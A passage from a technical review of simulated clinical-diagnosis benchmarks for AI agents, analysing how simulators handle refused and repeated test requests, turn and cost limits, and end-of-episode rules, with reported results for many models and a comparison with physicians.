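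Qiu and colleagues had DiagGym regenerate the test results of 863 patients, about 41 per patient, and compared them with the real ones. GPT-4o judged 96.9% of the generated sequences free of contradictions, compared with 88.8% when DeepSeek-V3 generated the results. DiagGym's numerical results varied slightly less than the real ones (a normalised variance of 4.65 versus 5.31), so unusual values may be a little too rare.

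But this comparison works only for tests that the patients had. Patients whose doctors ordered a lung scan differ from those whose doctors saw no need for one, so a good match in the first group is only weak evidence about the results a simulator has to invent for the second.

The Gatekeeper, like DiagGym, knows the final diagnosis, so its invented results might also make cases too easy. Zhu and colleagues found that knowing the diagnosis did not make a simulator's laboratory results more diagnostic. By one measure, the simulated results carried less information about the disease than real ones. This reduces the concern about DiagGym, but mainly for blood tests, because a scan report can come close to naming the disease in a single sentence.

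Zhu and colleagues also tried to measure the effect on an agent's accuracy, but the result was inconclusive. Even real laboratory results raised the accuracy of their 32-billion-parameter agent by only 1.9 percentage points, because doctors usually diagnose many of the 50 disease groups through imaging or procedures.

If invented results carry too little information, the benchmark would instead underrate an agent's choice to order a sensible test outside the record, because the result would be vaguer than one from a real laboratory.

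### EDBench-CP

EDBench-CP has the most detailed counts of what agents do after a refusal. Wu and colleagues built it from 9,302 visits to a Boston emergency department by patients with chest pain who were then admitted. The cases are more ordinary than published case reports, and the most common diagnosis at discharge is "chest pain".

The agent starts with the triage record (vital signs, urgency, severity of pain) and the patient's history. To limit hindsight, a language model rewrote each history to remove anything the doctors learned after the patient arrived. The agent then makes one request per step, for up to 20 steps, and sees the total cost so far. The history of earlier illnesses, the physical examination and the vital signs are free. An ECG costs $15 and a blood sample $45.

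When a patient had the same test several times, each order releases only the next result, so an agent has to order troponin three times to see three values. The simulator returns the same message, that no further result is available, whether the patient never had the test or the agent has already seen every result.

Wu and colleagues ran ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 400 of the visits. The table shows how often the models' requests returned nothing and what effect those requests had. The score is the average mark for the diagnosis, from 1 to 5.

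| Model | Requests with no result | Median cost per case | Median cost if refusals were free | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.4% | $105 | $93 | 3.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17.8% | $328 | $257 | 2.97 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 20.9% | $374 | $257 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.3% | $341 | $138 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.3% | $419 | $254 | 2.86 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.6% | $425 | $183 | 2.91 |
| Lingshu-32B | 33.2% | $327 | $105 | 2.73 |
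| MedGemma-27B | 39.7% | $332 | $138 | 3.03 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.6% | $389 | $140 | 2.82 |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 | 60.2% | $422 | $120 | 3.08 |

Depending on the model, agents spent between 32% and 84% of the money on requests that returned nothing, so charging for these refusals has a large effect on how the agents rank on cost. When refusals are free instead of charged, Hulu-Med moves from the ninth-lowest cost to the third-lowest, and Llama 4 Scout moves from the third-lowest to the highest. The agents also opened only 47% to 75% of the kinds of evidence available in the records before giving a diagnosis.

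In Wu and colleagues' results, the ranking by unavailable requests only weakly follows the ranking by score, with a rank correlation of about 0.4 across the ten models. Qwen3.8-27B leads on both measures. The paper says the two rankings broadly agree and places Hulu-Med and MedGemma in the lower half, but its own data rank them third and fourth by score.

A request that returns no result may still be reasonable, since a hospital could have done the test. In *DDx-TRACE*, an average of 26% of requests matched nothing that the agent could still open, with rates across 13 models ranging from 10% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 54% for MedGemma 27B. A low rate can result from predicting well which results are available or from making few requests. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate was low largely because it requested very little. It requested 1.5 scans per case and obtained 43% of the scans that physicians considered essential.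 GPT-5.4 had a much higher rate of unmatched requests (27%) but obtained 72% of the essential scans.

### Loops

Repeating a request after a final refusal is harder to defend. In EDBench-CP, several models repeatedly ordered the same absent test until the 20-step limit ended the episode. Hulu-Med was the worst case, with 1,969 orders for results that the records did not contain, almost five per patient. At least a quarter of its episodes lasted the full 20 steps, and in those episodes two thirds of its steps re-ordered an absent test, most often a CT angiogram.

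The prompt instructs the agent to actively exclude pulmonary embolism and aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). A CT angiogram is the obvious way to exclude both, but only 18% of the 9,302 patients had one, so an agent that follows the instruction literally may have no way to satisfy it. The instruction can't fully explain the agents' trouble, though, because all ten models had the same prompt and Qwen3.8-27B rarely had any.

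Wu and colleagues conclude that a looping model doesn't understand the patient's current state. A more specific explanation is that the refusal leaves the agent's medical reasoning unchanged. The information-gain formula shows how this can happen. Let q be the probability, in the agent's view, that the simulator has a result for request a. If the refusal itself carries no information about the disease, the expected gain from the request is:

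`q × EIG(a | h)`

In the earlier example, the CT scan had an information gain of 0.36 bits. If the agent thinks a result is 80% likely to exist (q = 0.8), requesting the scan has an expected gain of 0.29 bits. If the request is refused and the agent accepts the refusal as final, q and the expected gain both fall to zero. If the agent instead takes the refusal to mean "not yet" and lowers q only to 0.5, the expected gain is still 0.18 bits. The agent then orders the scan again if no other test offers more. An agent that leaves q out of the calculation would keep ordering the scan indefinitely.

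An agent can also repeat a request without calculating anything. The patient, the feared disease and the best test for it haven't changed, so the same request still looks right. If this explanation is right, the wording of the refusal matters a good deal, and "yet" is a poor choice in ROUNDS-Bench's reply.

Forgetting is a less likely cause, because the model's input in EDBench-CP includes all earlier requests and replies at every step. Wu and colleagues set the input limit at 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) after shorter limits cut off long episodes in pilot runs.

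Repeated requests seem to be concentrated in smaller models. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), another benchmark of clinical agents, reports that frontier models, the most capable ones, repeat themselves in at most 1.2% of their turns. DoctorAgent-RL, a medical agent with 7 billion parameters, spends 36.7% of its turns asking for information it already has, or 48.9% counting duplicate examinations and tests. EDBench-CP's ten models did not include the largest commercial systems, so the loops it found may be little evidence of how those systems behave. *DDx-TRACE* included several of them, and they asked for many absent studies, but its figures don't show how many of those requests were repeats.

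### Requests that the simulator cannot carry out

In 211 of the 4,000 episodes, an agent asked for something that EDBench-CP cannot do. Most of these requests were for managing the patient, such as giving treatment, calling a consultant or waiting to repeat a measurement. Others were for tests that are not on the menu, mainly stress tests and coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries that supply the heart. The rest were badly formed orders.

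Wu and colleagues count these requests as failures to follow instructions, but add that the models don't seem to lack medical knowledge. The limited menu of tests and actions is surely part of the cause, since an emergency doctor who suspects a heart attack would call a cardiologist, and coronary angiography may well be the next test. The requests to wait are the most interesting, because they suggest that some agents had identified a second measurement as useful but had no proper way to request a delay.

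### When a repeat is necessary

Damaged heart muscle releases troponin over several hours, so an early sample can be normal during a heart attack. Standard protocols therefore call for serial testing, with a second sample three or six hours after the first.

Suppose a man arrives one hour after his pain began, with a 30% chance of a heart attack. At this stage, troponin is raised in 60% of heart attacks and in 10% of other patients. (These numbers are invented too.) A normal result lowers his risk to:

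`0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.16`

That is too high to rule out a heart attack. Repeating the test a minute later would add almost no information, because his blood would hardly have changed. But suppose a test three hours later finds raised troponin in 95% of the heart attacks that the first one missed, and again in 10% of patients without a heart attack. A second normal result would then lower his risk to about 1%. A repeat order under the same test name can therefore be useful if enough time has passed.

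In EDBench-CP, agents that missed a heart attack had typically seen about one troponin result when three were available. In one such case, the patient was a 60-year-old woman on dialysis whose troponin was 39 times the upper limit of normal. Kidney failure can keep troponin high for years, so doctors need to know whether it is rising. Qwen3.8-27B wrote "Need to see if it's rising", then ordered a chest X-ray and never repeated the blood test. It also cited a normal CK-MB, another marker of heart damage, although her blood results didn't include one. It diagnosed chest pain unrelated to the heart, but correctly diagnosed a heart attack when given the complete record at once.

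An agent doesn't always need to repeat the test, however. When a 55-year-old man had a normal troponin but a high D-dimer in the same blood sample, the same model ordered a CT angiogram. The model diagnosed his pulmonary embolism in four steps, with a single troponin test. More troponin results also wouldn't have prevented every error. Across all diseases, 45% of the failed episodes failed again when the model had the full record.

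The agents' instructions may also partly explain the missing repeats. Wu and colleagues told four emergency physicians working through the same cases that pressing a button again would bring up the next result. The agents were not told this, only that the name of the blood test affects which sample they get, and they were urged to keep costs down. An agent could reasonably conclude that a second order would waste $45.

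Whether a simulator can support serial testing depends on how much of the patient record its builders include. Wu and colleagues included laboratory results from up to 12 hours after the patient left the emergency department, and with that window 74% of patients have at least two troponin results. If the window had closed when the patient left, only 21.5% would have, and the simulator would have refused most correct orders for a second troponin.

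Simulators that generate test results have their own difficulty accounting for time. DiagGym can return a second troponin result that fits the first, but in Qiu and colleagues' formulation, the history lists tests and results without times. It therefore doesn't directly show whether the two tests were three minutes or three hours apart.

### Banning repeats

The crudest remedy is to forbid repeats. Zhan and colleagues prompt the agent never to request the same thing twice, even if the first attempt failed, and to check its previous requests before each turn. The agent loses little by this in ROUNDS-Bench, because the record has only one text for each test and a repeat would return the same text. Zhan and colleagues don't compare runs with and without the rule, so its effect on loops is unknown.

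In EDBench-CP, the same ban on repeated requests would block useful results. Wu and colleagues publish a sample sequence of 12 requests for the 55-year-old man. Three of them, two for vital signs and one for troponin, repeat an earlier request, and all three return something new. The later blood sample also includes a raised NT-proBNP, a sign of strain on the heart, which fits a large embolism.

A narrower rule would work better. The program could let the agent repeat a request as long as it returns new results, and block it after the first refusal. This would be safe in EDBench-CP because the record is already complete and a refusal is always final. Each absent test would use up at most one step, and the agent could still order serial troponins.

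The simulator already flags every request that has no result, so a rule that blocks repeats of these requests would take little work to add. Wu and colleagues use the flags only to analyse finished episodes. Nobody knows yet whether a blocked agent would use the saved steps to order a more useful test or just guess sooner. Hulu-Med's fairly high score suggests that repeated requests waste steps and money but don't always spoil the diagnosis, so the gain in accuracy could be small.

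Repeated requests are harder to detect automatically when agents write them in their own words, since "CTA chest" and "CT pulmonary angiogram" can mean the same scan. *DDx-TRACE* uses a program that compares requests by wording, type of scan, body region and use of contrast dye.

A fixed menu can also lead to the opposite error, in which two different requests are counted as one. In an EDBench-CP case of aortic dissection, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found the tear on a chest scan, then ordered a scan of the whole aorta to see how far it extended. The menu has only one kind of CT angiogram, so the order counted as a repeat, returned nothing and added $281 to a total bill of $655. Wu and colleagues point out that the agent had twice concluded that the first scan was sufficient, but requesting a wider scan is still different from repeating the same request in a loop.

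### Clearer replies and better records of past requests

Another approach is to give the agent better information and let it decide. At every turn, *DDx-TRACE* shows the agent its past requests, the outcome of each, and the reason for any refusal. It also states at the start how many studies the record contains, so an agent that has seen them all can tell that none are left.

These features are sensible, but *DDx-TRACE* has no comparison run without the list. MedGemma 27B had the list and still made unmatched requests more than half the time. That figure includes first requests for absent studies, which the list can't prevent, so it doesn't show whether the list reduces repeats. The looping agents in EDBench-CP already had the full transcript, so any benefit of such a list would have to come from making the outcomes easier to find.

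The wording of refusals is probably the easiest thing to improve. EDBench-CP's single message could be split into two, one for tests the patient never had and one for tests whose results the agent has already received. A more realistic simulator would need a third message for samples still in the laboratory. The agent could then ask again later if a result is pending and move on if the patient never had the test.

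More precise messages also reveal more about the real workup. For example, a message that a third troponin is pending shows that the doctors were worried enough to order one. None of these benchmarks has compared different wordings, so neither the benefit of precision nor the amount of information leaked has been measured.

Serial testing also requires the agent to control when a test is repeated. EDBench-CP attaches a simulated time to each reply, but the agent has no action for waiting. Wu and colleagues did not test an action such as "wait three hours, then repeat the troponin", which would turn some of the impossible requests into valid ones and let a loop detector distinguish a planned second sample from an immediate repeat.

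Training is the only remedy supported by some measurements. *GPAgentBench-2K* includes a 7-billion-parameter agent, trained for the benchmark, that repeats questions in only 1.0% of its turns, about the same as GPT-5.4. It also duplicates fewer examinations and tests than the model it was trained from. DoctorAgent-RL, which has the same number of parameters, repeats questions in more than a third of its turns, so small models don't necessarily repeat themselves often. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training reduced repetition, and an agent that has learned to avoid duplicates might also skip useful repeats, such as a second troponin test.

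## Turn limits, request limits and prices

What a refused or repeated request costs the agent depends on the constraint that the simulator's developers chose:

- A turn limit caps the number of actions in a case, whatever the actions are.
- A request budget caps tests and examinations, by number or by total price. Questions to the patient don't count.
- A price list caps nothing but charges for each test. The agent may see the bill as it grows, or researchers may add it up only when they score the case.

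These constraints can favor different choices. In EDBench-CP, the chest pain simulator, even free requests, such as examining the patient, use up a step. An agent short of money should ask questions and examine the patient first, but one short of steps may do better to go straight to a scan.

### What counts against a limit

In AgentClinic, Schmidgall and colleagues give the agent 20 turns, count each question or test as one turn, and ask for the diagnosis after the last turn. In EDBench-CP, Wu and colleagues allow 20 steps but count the diagnosis as one of them, so the agent can make at most 19 requests. A badly formed reply doesn't use up a step there, but three of them end the case with the lowest score.

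In *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents have 32 steps to question a simulated patient, operate clinical tools and record a diagnosis. They can use at most ten of those steps to talk with the patient.

| Simulator | Limit | What uses it up | The final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic | 20 turns | Questions and tests | Comes after the last turn |
| Ravenda and colleagues | 50 turns | Questions and tests | Comes after the last turn |
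| EDBench-CP | 20 steps | Every request, including free, refused and repeated ones | Uses one step |
| KlinikeBench | 32 steps, 10 of them with the patient | Conversation and tool calls | Is a tool call |
| *DDx-TRACE* | 6 imaging requests within 8 turns | Requests, including refused and repeated ones | Uses a turn but no request |
| *STAGE-Med* | 6 steps for each agent | One question or test per step | Comes after the last step |
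| Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark | None | Tests and visits add to a bill | Free |

*MedAction* has no separate final turn, because the agent must state its current best diagnosis on every one of its eight turns.

Simulators also differ in whether they tell the agent the limit. The *MedAction* prompt states it, so the agent can plan around it. The EDBench-CP prompt doesn't mention its 20-step limit, and an agent learns of it only on reaching the last step.

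### Ten turns with the chest pain patient

Suppose the agent treating the woman with chest pain has ten turns, including one for the diagnosis. It makes three routine requests, then two that the simulator refuses, then repeats one of the refused requests. The bill uses EDBench-CP's prices, simplified so that each blood test needs its own $45 sample.

| Turn | Action | Reply | Tests and examinations so far | Bill so far |
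|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask what the pain is like | Sharp, sudden, worse on breathing in | 0 | $0 |
| 2 | Request an ECG | Fast heartbeat, otherwise normal | 1 | $15 |
| 3 | Request troponin | Normal | 2 | $60 |
| 4 | Request a D-dimer | No result available | 3 | $105 |
| 5 | Request a chest X-ray | No result available | 4 | $138 |
| 6 | Request the D-dimer again | No result available | 5 | $183 |
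| 7 | Ask about recent operations | Knee operation three weeks ago | 5 | $183 |
| 8 | Examine the legs | Left calf swollen | 6 | $183 |
| 9 | Request a CT scan of the lung arteries | Clot in the right lung | 7 | $464 |
| 10 | Diagnose pulmonary embolism | Episode ends | 7 | $464 |

The agent uses every turn, so one more repeat would have forced it to skip the question about operations, the leg examination or the scan.

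With a budget of six tests and examinations, the same agent would have run out just before the scan. A $400 budget would also have ruled out the scan, which costs $281, because the agent had already spent $183. If refusals didn't count toward either budget, the agent could have followed the same medical reasoning with only four tests and examinations and $341, within both budgets.

### Changing the turn limit

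Schmidgall and colleagues varied the turn limit for GPT-4 on AgentClinic's examination cases. The model dates from 2023, so how its scores changed with the limit matters more than the scores themselves.

| Turns allowed | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's accuracy | 25% | 38% | 52% | 48% | 43% |

GPT-4 was much less accurate at short limits because it sometimes had too little evidence to diagnose correctly and sometimes gave no diagnosis.

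The decline after 20 turns is less certain. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that the longer transcript was hard for the model to process, which is plausible for a model of that age. But the benchmark has only 215 of these cases, so the drop from 52% to 48% could easily be chance, and the drop to 43% is borderline statistically significant.

*STAGE-Med*, from November 2026, gives some evidence on much looser limits. It uses 500 MIMIC cases and an older model, Qwen2.5-72B. Each system names five possible diagnoses, and the score is how often at least one falls in the right disease category, averaged over a strict and a looser definition. The default limit is six steps per agent, so a team of agents can make many more than six requests per case.

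| System | Requests allowed per case | Score | Tokens used per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main complaint only | 0 | 31.4% | 318 |
| One agent, 6 steps | 6 | 37.0% | 12,347 |
| Three agents, 6 steps each | 18 | 35.5% | 36,895 |
| Three agents, 24 steps each | 72 | 38.0% | 162,565 |
| Four agents, 6 steps each | 24 | 38.3% | 49,193 |
| *STAGE-Med*, 6 steps for each of four agents | 24 | 43.6% | 26,583 |

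With a limit of 24 steps instead of 6, the three-agent team scored 2.5 points higher but used 4.4 times as many tokens. A single agent with six requests did almost as well. One likely reason is that the simulator releases only data from the patient's first day in hospital, so there may be little left to find after the first dozen requests.

*STAGE-Med* does better with 24 requests than the three-agent team does with 72. It has specialist agents for the history, laboratory tests and imaging, plus a fourth agent that can request anything, and it merges the specialists' list of diagnoses with the fourth agent's. The specialists alone score 38.4% and the fourth agent alone scores 34.5%, so most of the gain comes from combining two independent investigations.

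Fang and colleagues tested current models on 50 of KlinikeBench's 333 tasks. An agent succeeds only if it names the right disease, asks every question on a clinician's checklist and completes every required action.

| Step limit | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (default) | 28% | 34% | 20% |
| 45 | 34% | 36% | 26% |
| 60 | 32% | 40% | 22% |
| None | 36% | 38% | 26% |

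Each task is worth two points, so the differences amount to a few cases. All nine scores at limits above the default of 32 steps are higher than the same model's score at 32, which suggests a small benefit from extra steps, but there is no clear trend beyond 45. The number of turns with the patient stayed fixed at ten. The agents could use the extra steps for tests and other tool calls but not for more questions, so the experiment did not test the effect of a longer interview.

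### Putting a price on each test

The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark of Nori and colleagues bills the agent for visits and tests in each of its 304 published cases, but sets no turn limit. A language model translates every order into standard US billing codes, which are priced using a large health system's 2023 price list. Each visit costs $300, however many questions and physical examinations it includes. Ordering a test ends the visit, so an agent saves money by asking all its questions before it orders anything.

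Nori and colleagues use money as a rough stand-in for other burdens, such as invasiveness and delay. A test's price doesn't always reflect these burdens, since a cheap test can be painful.

They designed MAI-DxO, their panel of simulated physicians, to keep this bill down. A single language model plays five roles:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diseases, with probabilities, and updates it after each finding.
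- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best separate those diseases.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. It can run in five modes. In the cheapest, it answers from the opening summary alone. In the second, it can ask questions but not order tests. The third, budgeted mode estimates the price of each order in advance, tracks the total against a maximum, and lets the panel cancel tests that look too expensive. The fourth has no budget. The fifth and most expensive is an ensemble, which runs several panels independently and has another panel choose the best answer.

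| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, budgeted | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The budgeted panel is about as accurate as o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, working alone, at less than a third of the cost. The ensemble is 5.6 percentage points more accurate than the budgeted panel but costs $4,788 more per case, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That might be worth paying to find a curable cancer but not a condition with no treatment.

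One case shows how the panel can save money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the diagnosis with a blood test, for a total of $795.

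The comparison with o3 probably overstates the panel's advantage, though. The prompt for o3 alone doesn't mention cost and tells the model to ask enough questions and request enough tests to reach a diagnosis, while MAI-DxO has a role devoted to saving money. Nori and colleagues don't report how o3 would have done if simply told to keep costs down, so some of the savings may come from that instruction rather than the panel. The cost reduction was statistically significant, but the panel's small gain in accuracy over o3 without a budget was not.

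*GraphDx* (2026) includes test costs in a calculation instead of relying on a simulated colleague to consider them. Language models build a graph that links diseases to findings and tests, and records how useful and expensive each test is. A fixed procedure then scores the evidence and plans the next request. Across three language models, success rates rose from 50–68% to 79–93% and test costs fell by 20–54%. The graph also gives the agent organised medical knowledge, so these improvements can't be attributed to the price information alone.

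### The comparison with physicians

The physicians' score of 19.9% attracted the most criticism. In posts reproduced in *What did they create?* (2025), Dr Dominic Ng called the comparison "rigged" because the physicians could not search for symptoms, use medical databases, consult colleagues or call specialists. He also objected that the benchmark does not measure whether an agent can recognise when more tests would do more harm than good.

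Nori and colleagues reply that the original cases are online, so a search could have led the physicians straight to the answer. Some search engines also display AI-generated summaries, which might have given hints. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft's announcement of the results (King and Nori, 2025), gives the reason as a fair comparison with "raw human performance".

The reply gives a reason for banning web searches, but not for stopping physicians from asking a colleague or opening a printed textbook. The choice of physicians also matters, because seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that such doctors might refer complex cases to specialists. On average, the physicians spent 11.8 minutes on each case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests.

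Some features of the comparison were neutral or favoured the physicians. Neither the physicians nor the models could search the web. The physicians worked on the 56 newest cases, on which the AI agents tended to score higher than on the full set of 304. Even the best physician, at 41%, was less accurate than GPT-4o alone. The results are therefore good evidence that these systems outperform unaided generalists on rare, difficult cases, but not that they outperform a hospital, where a generalist may mainly help by sending such a patient to the right department.

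### What agents bought in EDBench-CP

Wu and colleagues tested ten agents on more ordinary cases, where ordering every study in a patient's record once would cost $608 on average. Six of the agents spent an average of $500 to $610 per case, and each diagnosed fewer than half of the cases correctly. Qwen3.8-27B was the most accurate and spent about a third of what ordering every study would cost.

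Wu and colleagues plotted the share of all cases that each agent diagnosed correctly at or below a given cost. At $100, Qwen3.8-27B had correctly diagnosed a quarter of the cases, while no other agent had passed 12%. Most of the other curves stay low until about $200 and then climb steeply. Hulu-Med, which kept reordering absent tests, averaged $1,131 and made a fifth of its correct diagnoses only after spending more than $1,600.

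These curves sort finished episodes by cost, so they don't show how an agent would behave with a real budget of $100. It might skip the CT scan, ask more questions or guess. The MAI-DxO budgets are a better test of this behavior because the panel had the budget information while choosing its actions.

Spending also depended little on the patient. Across disease categories, the median bill pooled over all ten agents stayed between $290 and $412, while the median cost of a full workup ranged from $438 to $862. Most agents' median bills were close to $341, the price of an ECG, one blood sample and a CT angiogram. These agents seem to have ordered much the same tests for everyone, as GPT-4o did when it chose the same three tests for nearly every diabetes case.

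Wu and colleagues measured how well agents chose tests. They scored each model with no test results and with the complete record, then calculated how much of the improvement between the two scores it achieved when it had to order tests itself. Qwen3.8-27B achieved 74% of the improvement, while Gemma 4 31B achieved only 27%, although it spent 98% of what a full workup costs.

If refusals were free, the highest median bill would be 2.8 times the lowest instead of 4.0 times, but Qwen3.8-27B would still be the cheapest agent.

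In Nori and colleagues' results, more accurate models tended to spend more, especially the reasoning models, while in EDBench-CP the most accurate agent spent the least. Differences between the simulators may explain much of this apparent disagreement. Nori and colleagues' Gatekeeper returns a finding for every proper order, and the rare diseases in their cases often need an expensive test to confirm. In EDBench-CP, agents spend a large share of their money on tests that return nothing, and many patients have nothing more specific than "chest pain".

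The last few tests in a full workup can also improve the diagnosis very little for what they cost. *SCOPE-AD* (2026) trains an agent to choose which tests to buy and to classify people as having normal cognition, mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease. The agent scores 77.7% on a measure that gives the three groups equal weight, at an average cost of $50.46. Running every test adds 1.89 points and costs roughly 117 times as much. The saving is unlikely to be as large in open-ended diagnosis, which has far more than three possible answers.

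### Haste, padding and drift

A tight limit can make an agent diagnose too soon. GPT-4's losses at 10 and 15 turns are the clearest example, but prices can have the same effect without any cap. Qwen3.8-27B's median bill for diseases of the aorta was $193, less than the $281 price of the CT angiogram that would have settled the diagnosis in many cases. It therefore diagnosed at least half of these patients without that scan. The group has only 16 patients, but it shows that a low bill is not always a sign of good judgement.

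In pulmonary embolism cases, 84% of diagnoses across all ten agents were correct when the agent had ordered a CT angiogram, and 44% when it hadn't. Part of that gap must arise because an agent that already suspects an embolism is more likely to order the scan. Still, an agent that skips the scan to save $281 may miss the one result that would have corrected its diagnosis.

Nori and colleagues describe a similar "false economy" in weaker models. These models spent little because they considered too few diseases and never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the right one. A larger budget alone wouldn't have helped them much.

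When limits are loose, an agent can pad a workup with requests that add to the bill but not to the evidence, as Hulu-Med did. *DDx-TRACE* tells its agents not to request imaging just to use up the budget. King and Nori think an AI system with no cost constraints might order every possible test, regardless of the discomfort or delay for the patient.

Drift is worse than padding because the extra material leads the agent away from the correct diagnosis it would have given earlier. GPT-4's decline after 20 turns may be an example. None of the three current models that Fang and colleagues tested did worse with a looser limit than with the default, so drift may be less of a problem for newer models, at least at these lengths.

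No single limit prevents both kinds of error. A limit of five steps would have done no harm in the EDBench-CP episode where Qwen3.8-27B found a pulmonary embolism in four, but it would be too low for a patient who needs three troponin tests, an ECG and a scan.

### Comparing scores across different limits

GPT-4's accuracy in AgentClinic ranged from 25% to 52%, depending only on the turn limit. If one developer reported a model's accuracy at 10 turns and another reported the same model's at 20, readers could easily conclude that the second developer's model was twice as good.

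MAI-DxO can ask up to five questions or order up to three tests in one turn, so ten turns could contain 50 questions. Matching the number of turns therefore wouldn't match the number of requests. Nori and colleagues also ran MAI-DxO with one request per turn on the 56 newest cases. Accuracy stayed at 83.9%, but the average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991, probably because MAI-DxO could read each result before ordering the next test. The physicians made one request at a time, while the main results for the agents come from the version with several requests per turn.

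Dollar costs are also hard to compare. Qwen3.8-27B's median cost in EDBench-CP was $105 and MAI-DxO's cost was $2,396, but EDBench-CP uses Medicare prices, doesn't charge for the visit, and returns every result from a blood sample for $45. The patients also differ.

Pricing tests at one country's rates can make sensible decisions by doctors in another country look wasteful. The four emergency physicians who worked through EDBench-CP practise in China, where scans are cheap and quick to arrange. They ordered imaging in 93% of cases, compared with 66% for Qwen3.8-27B, and their median bill at US prices was $613.

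Benchmarks built from the same journal can differ just as much. On *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, GLM 5.3 Flash got 54.4% with Ravenda and colleagues' 50-turn limit, and MAI-DxO got 79.9% with a dollar budget. The first figure includes partly correct answers, and the second comes from a simulator that invents missing results, so the two figures don't show which system is better at choosing tests.

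A fair comparison would run every model in the same simulator at several limits and report how much of each limit each model used. Qwen3.8-27B's median episode in EDBench-CP lasted four of a possible 20 steps, so raising the limit to 40 would probably change its score very little. Hulu-Med, however, often reached the limit.

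## What happens when the limit is reached

When an agent reaches its limit without a diagnosis, the simulator needs a rule for ending the case. This rule, the fallback, can take several forms:

- Forced diagnosis: the simulator demands an answer, and the agent gives one from the evidence it has.
- Last leading hypothesis: a program takes the disease that the agent currently ranks first, without asking the agent again.
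- Empty answer: the case ends without a diagnosis, and researchers score it as wrong.
- Exclusion: researchers leave the case out of the results.
- Referral: the agent, or a program that supervises it, passes the case to a clinician.

Suppose the woman with chest pain has a normal troponin, the simulator has rejected the request for a D-dimer, and the agent reaches its limit before it can order the scan. Based on the invented probabilities used earlier, the probability of muscular pain is now 68%, pulmonary embolism 27% and heart attack 5%. The agent's leading hypothesis at the limit is therefore muscular pain, which is the wrong diagnosis.

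An agent forced to give a diagnosis can at least consider the harm of each error. If missing an embolism is ten times as bad as any other error, embolism can be the safest answer even when another diagnosis is more likely. An empty answer shows the reader that the patient still needs a diagnosis. In a referral, the agent can add that nobody has ruled out an embolism and that a scan is the obvious next step.

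### How each simulator ends the case

Most of the simulators force a diagnosis. In ROUNDS-Bench, Zhan and colleagues stop releasing information after ten turns and require the model to answer from what it has. The model must also list three findings from the replies it received that support its diagnosis. A model that used its turns requesting tests that were refused may not have three such findings, and the grader deducts marks if it invents one.

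In EDBench-CP, an agent that reaches step 20 gets the message "STOP: budget/step limit reached. Give your FINAL DIAGNOSIS now". This is the agent's first warning, and it comes too late to order the most important test. The algorithm published by Wu and colleagues doesn't specify what happens if the agent orders another test anyway, but their scoring scale gives a missing diagnosis 1 out of 5.

The diagnostic system in *EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) has a limit of 50 steps. A separate program normally has to approve the evidence before the agent can finish, but at the limit the algorithm returns a diagnosis even without that approval. An agent that finishes with approval also reports its confidence (high, medium or low), the main alternatives and the next steps. At the limit, the algorithm's last line returns only a "final diagnosis", and Zeng and colleagues don't explain how the system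 produces it.

Schmidgall and colleagues also force a diagnosis in AgentClinic, although GPT-4 sometimes gave none when the limit was short.

Agents in *DDx-TRACE* rank four possible diagnoses and give each a probability after every turn, so an agent that reaches the limit always has a leading diagnosis. That diagnosis alone would be an incomplete answer, because the agent states the disease's location only on the turn when it stops.

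The benchmark also records the first turn on which the agent has a sufficiently correct diagnosis at the top of its list and has seen every scan that physicians considered essential. If that never happens within the limit, the case is "unreached". A case can be unreached without a forced diagnosis, for example when the agent chooses to stop after one scan and misses the other essential scans.

| Simulator | At the limit | How the case is recorded |
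|---|---|---|
| ROUNDS-Bench | Forced diagnosis with three supporting findings | Same scale as a voluntary diagnosis |
| EDBench-CP | Forced diagnosis on the last step | Same scale, with 1 out of 5 for no diagnosis |
| EviDx | A diagnosis, even if the evidence check has not passed | Same grading as other diagnoses |
| AgentClinic | Forced diagnosis | A missing diagnosis lowers accuracy |
| *DDx-TRACE* | A ranked list already exists | "Unreached" if the agent never had the right diagnosis and all essential scans |

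The average number of turns an agent takes to reach a well-supported diagnosis depends on how researchers count the cases where it never reaches one. Suppose an agent with an eight-turn limit reaches such a diagnosis after three turns in six cases and never does in four others. The average is 3.0 turns if researchers leave out the four, but 5.4 if they count each as nine turns, one more than the limit. Either average is hard to interpret without the share of cases in which the agent reached a well-supported diagnosis, which *DDx-TRACE* reports separately.

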